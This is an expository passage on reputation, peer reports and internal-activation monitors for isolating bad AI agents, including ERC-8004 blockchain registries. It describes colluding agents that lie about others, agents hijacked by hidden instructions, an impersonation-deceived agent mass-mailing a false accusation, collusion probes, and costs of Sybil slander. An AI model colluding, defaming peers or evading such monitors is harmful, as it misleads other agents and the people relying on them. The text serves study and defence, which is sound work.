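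Reports can also work without a numerical score. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which one agent, the donor, can give up a small payoff to give a randomly matched partner a larger one. No pair meets twice, so the partner cannot return the favour. After each round, the recipient publicly comments on the donor in one of five tones, and later partners can read these comments before deciding whether to help.

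Six of the eight models never helped anyone without such gossip, but with it the models helped in 60% to 100% of cases. Agents also gradually stopped helping one that always refused to help others, which isolated it without a threshold or a vote.

Zhu and colleagues then added two colluders that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the colluders ended up worse off than the honest agents, which compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted false criticism. This result is based on average payoffs, so it doesn't show how often honest agents were refused help because of a lie.

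Even sincere ratings can be biased. In *Agents-as-Peers*, a 2026 experiment with 12 agents that graded each other's answers, the grades closely matched accuracy on two standard tests. But they also depended on whether the grader could see who had written an answer, the order of the answers, and how strict the grader was. A system that isolates agents below a fixed score could therefore exclude some because they happened to get strict graders.

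Using a central judge instead of peer ratings prevents agents from harming one another's scores with false ratings, but everyone has to trust the judge. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), an agent's score rises or falls according to how much it contributed to a good or bad group answer. One method uses a language model to estimate this contribution. The score determines how much weight the agent's next answer gets, and no agent is removed. With three adversarial agents out of five, this scoring raised one group's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%.

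False accusations can also come from agents that are not malicious. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told it that someone had committed a serious offence. The agent emailed the fabricated accusation to its full mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. EscRepVote would treat a deceived accuser like this the same as one that lied.

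### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Some detectors look for bad agents by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, rather than by using reports or visible conduct. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AcMAS, designed to detect agents compromised by hidden instructions, manipulated tools or false memories.

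AcMAS first averages the activations from runs known to be normal, after scaling each one to length 1. About 50 runs are enough. It then calculates how far an agent's current activation h points away from this average μ:

δ = 1 − (h / |h|) · μ

If δ exceeds a limit, which was 0.12 in the experiments, AcMAS flags the agent. Agents that run on different models need separate averages.

In tests with five kinds of data, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.95 and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases. This rate would be too high for automatic removal, because 15 independent checks with a 5% error rate would flag 54% of honest agents at least once.

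AcMAS keeps the agents it flags in the group, shifts their activations towards the normal average and has them write their response again. In one test, five specialised agents had to combine information from several documents. The group produced a final answer in 96% of cases with AcMAS, but in only 68% when an earlier detector removed the suspects, because the others couldn't do the missing agents' work. Time to isolation and false exclusions don't measure the effect of losing a specialist.

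The main obstacle in an open system is access. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes related detectors that need the activations of every agent. It lists several situations in which somebody has them:

- A company runs all the agents itself.
- Evaluators test a system before release.
- Operators run open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.
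- A provider monitors its own models.

When agents belong to different owners, usually nobody can inspect the internals of all of them. An owner could also withhold its agent's activations or submit ones recorded from an honest run instead. Peer reports rely only on behavior that other agents can observe.

Activations can also reveal what an agent was told without revealing what it decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members received a secret instruction to push the group towards a particular option. Other members received the same instruction with a note that they had decided not to go along, and they refused. A re-implementation of AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of those who refused, so isolating every flagged agent would exclude most of the agents that had refused.

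Mohsin and Rahman also let agents choose whether to collude and trained a detector on their choices. With the instruction removed from the text, the detector ranked an agent that joined above one that refused about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts.

Peer reports would also have missed many of these attempts. In 57% of them, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote, so the other members had nothing to report until the votes were cast.

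## Public reputation records for AI agents in 2026

The agents in these experiments could report only other members of the same simulation. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to publish feedback about an AI agent on Ethereum, where every other agent can read it. The feedback follows ERC-8004, a standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other, but which provides no way to exclude anyone.

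### Who can leave feedback

Under the ERC-8004 standard, an owner enters an agent in the Identity Registry, which issues a token for it and links to a file describing its services. Clients then rate the agent in the Reputation Registry. Both registries are programs on a blockchain. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that they run on more than 20 networks, although the standard was still a draft in September 2026.

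Any address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. Reviewers do not have to register, pay a deposit or show that they have dealt with the agent. Each entry contains a number, which can be negative, and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as response time. It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. An entry can therefore serve as a rating or as an accusation with evidence, but the registry doesn't check the evidence.

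In earlier drafts, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This would have stopped strangers from slandering the agent, but its owner could still have authorised fake clients to praise it. A dishonest agent could also have refused to authorise a client it meant to cheat.

Only the address that left an entry can withdraw it, and the withdrawn entry stays in the public history. Quicknode (2026), which calculates its own scores from these records, treats an agent as less reliable if clients withdraw many entries about it. A hostile reviewer might therefore be able to harm an agent by repeatedly posting praise and withdrawing it.

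Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets anyone attach a response to an entry. For example, an agent can show that it paid a refund, or an outside service can mark the entry as spam. A response doesn't change the rating, and nobody decides who is right.

### Validation and exclusion

The standard also defines a Validation Registry, where an agent can ask a named validator to check a piece of its work. The validator answers with a score from 0 to 100. To check the work, it might put down a deposit that it loses if it lies and then repeat the task, or it might verify a proof from secure hardware that a particular program ran.

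Validation could provide better evidence than a client's opinion, but the agent chooses which work to have checked and who checks it. A dishonest agent can submit only its honest work or never request validation. Validation would therefore help good agents prove themselves more than it would expose bad ones.

The Validation Registry is not yet part of the official deployment. Singh writes that it went back for rework, and *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, the documentation for the Base network, lists only the identity and reputation contracts.

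ERC-8004 has no function for excluding an agent. Clients can refuse to deal with an agent and marketplaces can hide it, but it stays registered and can keep working for others. Concordium's *CIS-8004*, a version for another blockchain, stores a status for each agent, with fields for the time and reason of any revocation.

Feedback also stays on the network where the client left it. An agent with a bad record on Base starts with no record on another network, much as an agent in the desktop grid left behind the accusations against it when it changed community. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across networks, but an owner would have little reason to link an identity that has a bad record.

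### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. Their data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback entries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
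| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. They did not count smart contracts as a common source, but unrelated customers of one exchange could still share a first funder, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine.

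Reviewers in the largest groups also seemed to behave automatically. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet had funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback on that network. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets then made no further transactions.

These figures do not show how many owners rate their own agents. An owner can get around the ban by using a new wallet, and the flags link reviewers to each other rather than to the owners of the agents they rated.

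At least 98.7% of entries on each network had no evidence of a payment or task behind them. The few with evidence were no more trustworthy. On Base, 92.6% of entries with a claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among entries without evidence.

Independent data are scarce, and the other studies that Xiong and colleagues found cover only Ethereum. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined about 34,000 Ethereum agents up to 9 June 2026. About 95% had no feedback, which agrees with the table, and agents rarely rated each other. Only 104 agents had three or more reviewers, so a rule requiring three accusers could not have isolated any of the others.

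*AgentValve* (2026), an October proposal for limiting the influence of Sybil identities, relies on figures from Xiong and colleagues. Neither they nor OB-David recorded which agents had misbehaved, so their data can't show how quickly feedback isolates bad agents or how often it harms good ones.

### The price of a false review

The median cost of posting an entry was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. The effect depends on how other agents read the record. The registry can calculate a plain average, but the agent that requests it must list the reviewers to include. If it includes everyone, a single entry can move the average to any target. For an agent with n entries averaging m, the number needed to reach a target of τ is

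v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. One entry of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Ignoring scores outside the range 0 to 100 prevents this, but when clients expect high scores, lowering an agent's average still costs less than restoring it. Suppose clients require an average of at least 90, and an agent has 20 reviews averaging 95. Two false zeros lower its average to 86, and it takes eight reviews of 100 to bring it back to 90. On Base, posting the two zeros would cost about half a cent, and posting the eight reviews about two cents.

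Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting the influence of reviewers with the same funder, and requiring proof of a real interaction. The median protects agents with many honest reviews. But in OB-David's data, nearly nine in ten rated agents had only one reviewer, so one false review could still change an agent's score.

Requiring a verified payment would make slander more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay the victim. It would do less against false praise, because an owner could pay their own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fees.

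### Votes weighted by reputation

ERC-8004 leaves readers to decide whose reports to believe. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses a narrower setting, in which AI agents maintain a shared knowledge base and vote on disputed entries. It proposes giving more voting weight to agents with better reputations. Johnson has partly implemented the protocol, but the results come from simulations.

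Each agent's local reputation is the beta score r = α / (α + β), where α is its total of good outcomes and β is its total of bad ones. Both start at 1. An agent's α rises when other agents accept its contribution or its vote matches the final decision. Its β rises when they reject its contribution, it votes against the final decision, or it receives a sanction.

Both totals shrink with time since the agent's last activity. At the simulated rate of 0.01 per round, they halve about every 69 rounds. This decay leaves r unchanged but gives new evidence more weight, as in Buchegger and Le Boudec's system.

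Suppose an agent has α = 40 and β = 10, which gives a reputation of 0.8. Five bad outcomes, each adding 1 to β, would lower it to 0.73. After 100 rounds of inactivity, α and β would fall to about 14.7 and 3.7, and the same five outcomes would then lower the reputation to 0.63.

The voting weight combines this reputation with a global trust value t, calculated much as in EigenTrust:

w = γr + (1 − γ)t

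The constant γ sets the balance, and the protocol limits how small or large w can be. Without rescaling, t would have little effect in a large group, because the average t among 100 agents is 0.01, while even a newcomer's r is 0.5.

The votes determine which outcomes count as good, so reputation partly measures agreement with the winning side. Johnson argues that honest agents will end up with higher reputations than malicious ones, but assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight, and acknowledges that this is circular. The argument supports the claim that an honest majority can maintain itself, but not that one will form.

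The same rule can entrench a dishonest majority. Suppose three colluders and two honest agents start with equal weight and disagree ten times, and the larger side always wins. If each vote adds 1 to α or β, the colluders' reputations rise to 0.92 and the honest agents' fall to 0.08.

Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 entries, with 30 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of accepted entries that were good.

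| Version | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Unweighted majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation helped more when fewer agents were honest, but hiding votes until everyone had voted made a larger difference in both settings. When votes were visible, some agents copied the voter with the highest reputation. The simulation did not test a malicious majority, because even in the setting with fewer honest agents, only 30% were malicious or built up trust to exploit it. The others included lazy, faulty and opportunistic agents.

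The protocol also provides for warnings, suspension and bans, but none took effect in the simulations, so the results don't show how well the protocol isolates bad agents. They show only how well reputation protected the knowledge base.

### A new model under the same name

A reputation is useful only if the agent behind the name still behaves as it did when it earned the reputation. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) objects that EigenTrust and similar methods assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with an agent whose code changes.

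A developer pointed out in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* that an agent's signature does not cover the language model it uses. Singh warns that feedback given before a model update describes the agent as it was before the update.

An owner can also sell an identity together with its reputation. When the owner transfers the token, the registry clears the agent's payment address but keeps the feedback. Other agents can at least see the transfer on the blockchain, whereas a change of model may leave no trace. But not every transfer is suspicious. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and sent 6,909 of them to different addresses.

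Replacing an agent's model can make its old score too high or too low. Suppose an agent earned 200 good reports and its owner then switches to a cheaper model that fails at every task. A plain beta score with a cutoff of 0.5 would isolate the agent only after 201 bad reports. The same delay occurs when an agent builds up trust in order to cheat, but a model switch can cause the problem without anyone planning it.

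If the owner of an agent with 20 bad reports and no good ones replaces its faulty model with a reliable one, the agent still needs 20 good reports to bring its score back to 0.5. Other agents may refuse to give it the work it needs to earn them.

A true accusation remains true after an agent's model is replaced, but the replacement changes how well the accusation predicts the agent's future conduct. If the old model invented test results by mistake, the accusation is weak evidence about the new one. If the owner told the agent to invent them, the accusation still matters, because the same owner can give the new model the same instruction.

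If a system deleted all records after every change, an owner could shed a bad record by making a trivial edit to the code, which amounts to whitewashing under the same name. The system could instead reduce the weight of old reports. If each old report counted a quarter as much after the change, isolating the agent with the cheaper model would take 51 bad reports instead of 201. Accusations about the owner's conduct could keep their full weight.

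Public reputation records for AI agents require knowing who owns an agent and when its code changes. Zhang and colleagues propose an identity that links the responsible user to the agent's code and a blockchain account. They also propose a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent can't earn trust in one field and exploit it in another.

They built a prototype to measure the overhead of the identity checks and tested the topic-based scores against colluding agents in simulation. They leave the thresholds for punishing agents and tests with larger, more varied workloads to future work. Checking an agent's code might also miss a change of model if the model runs on another company's servers, since that company can replace it without changing the agent's code.
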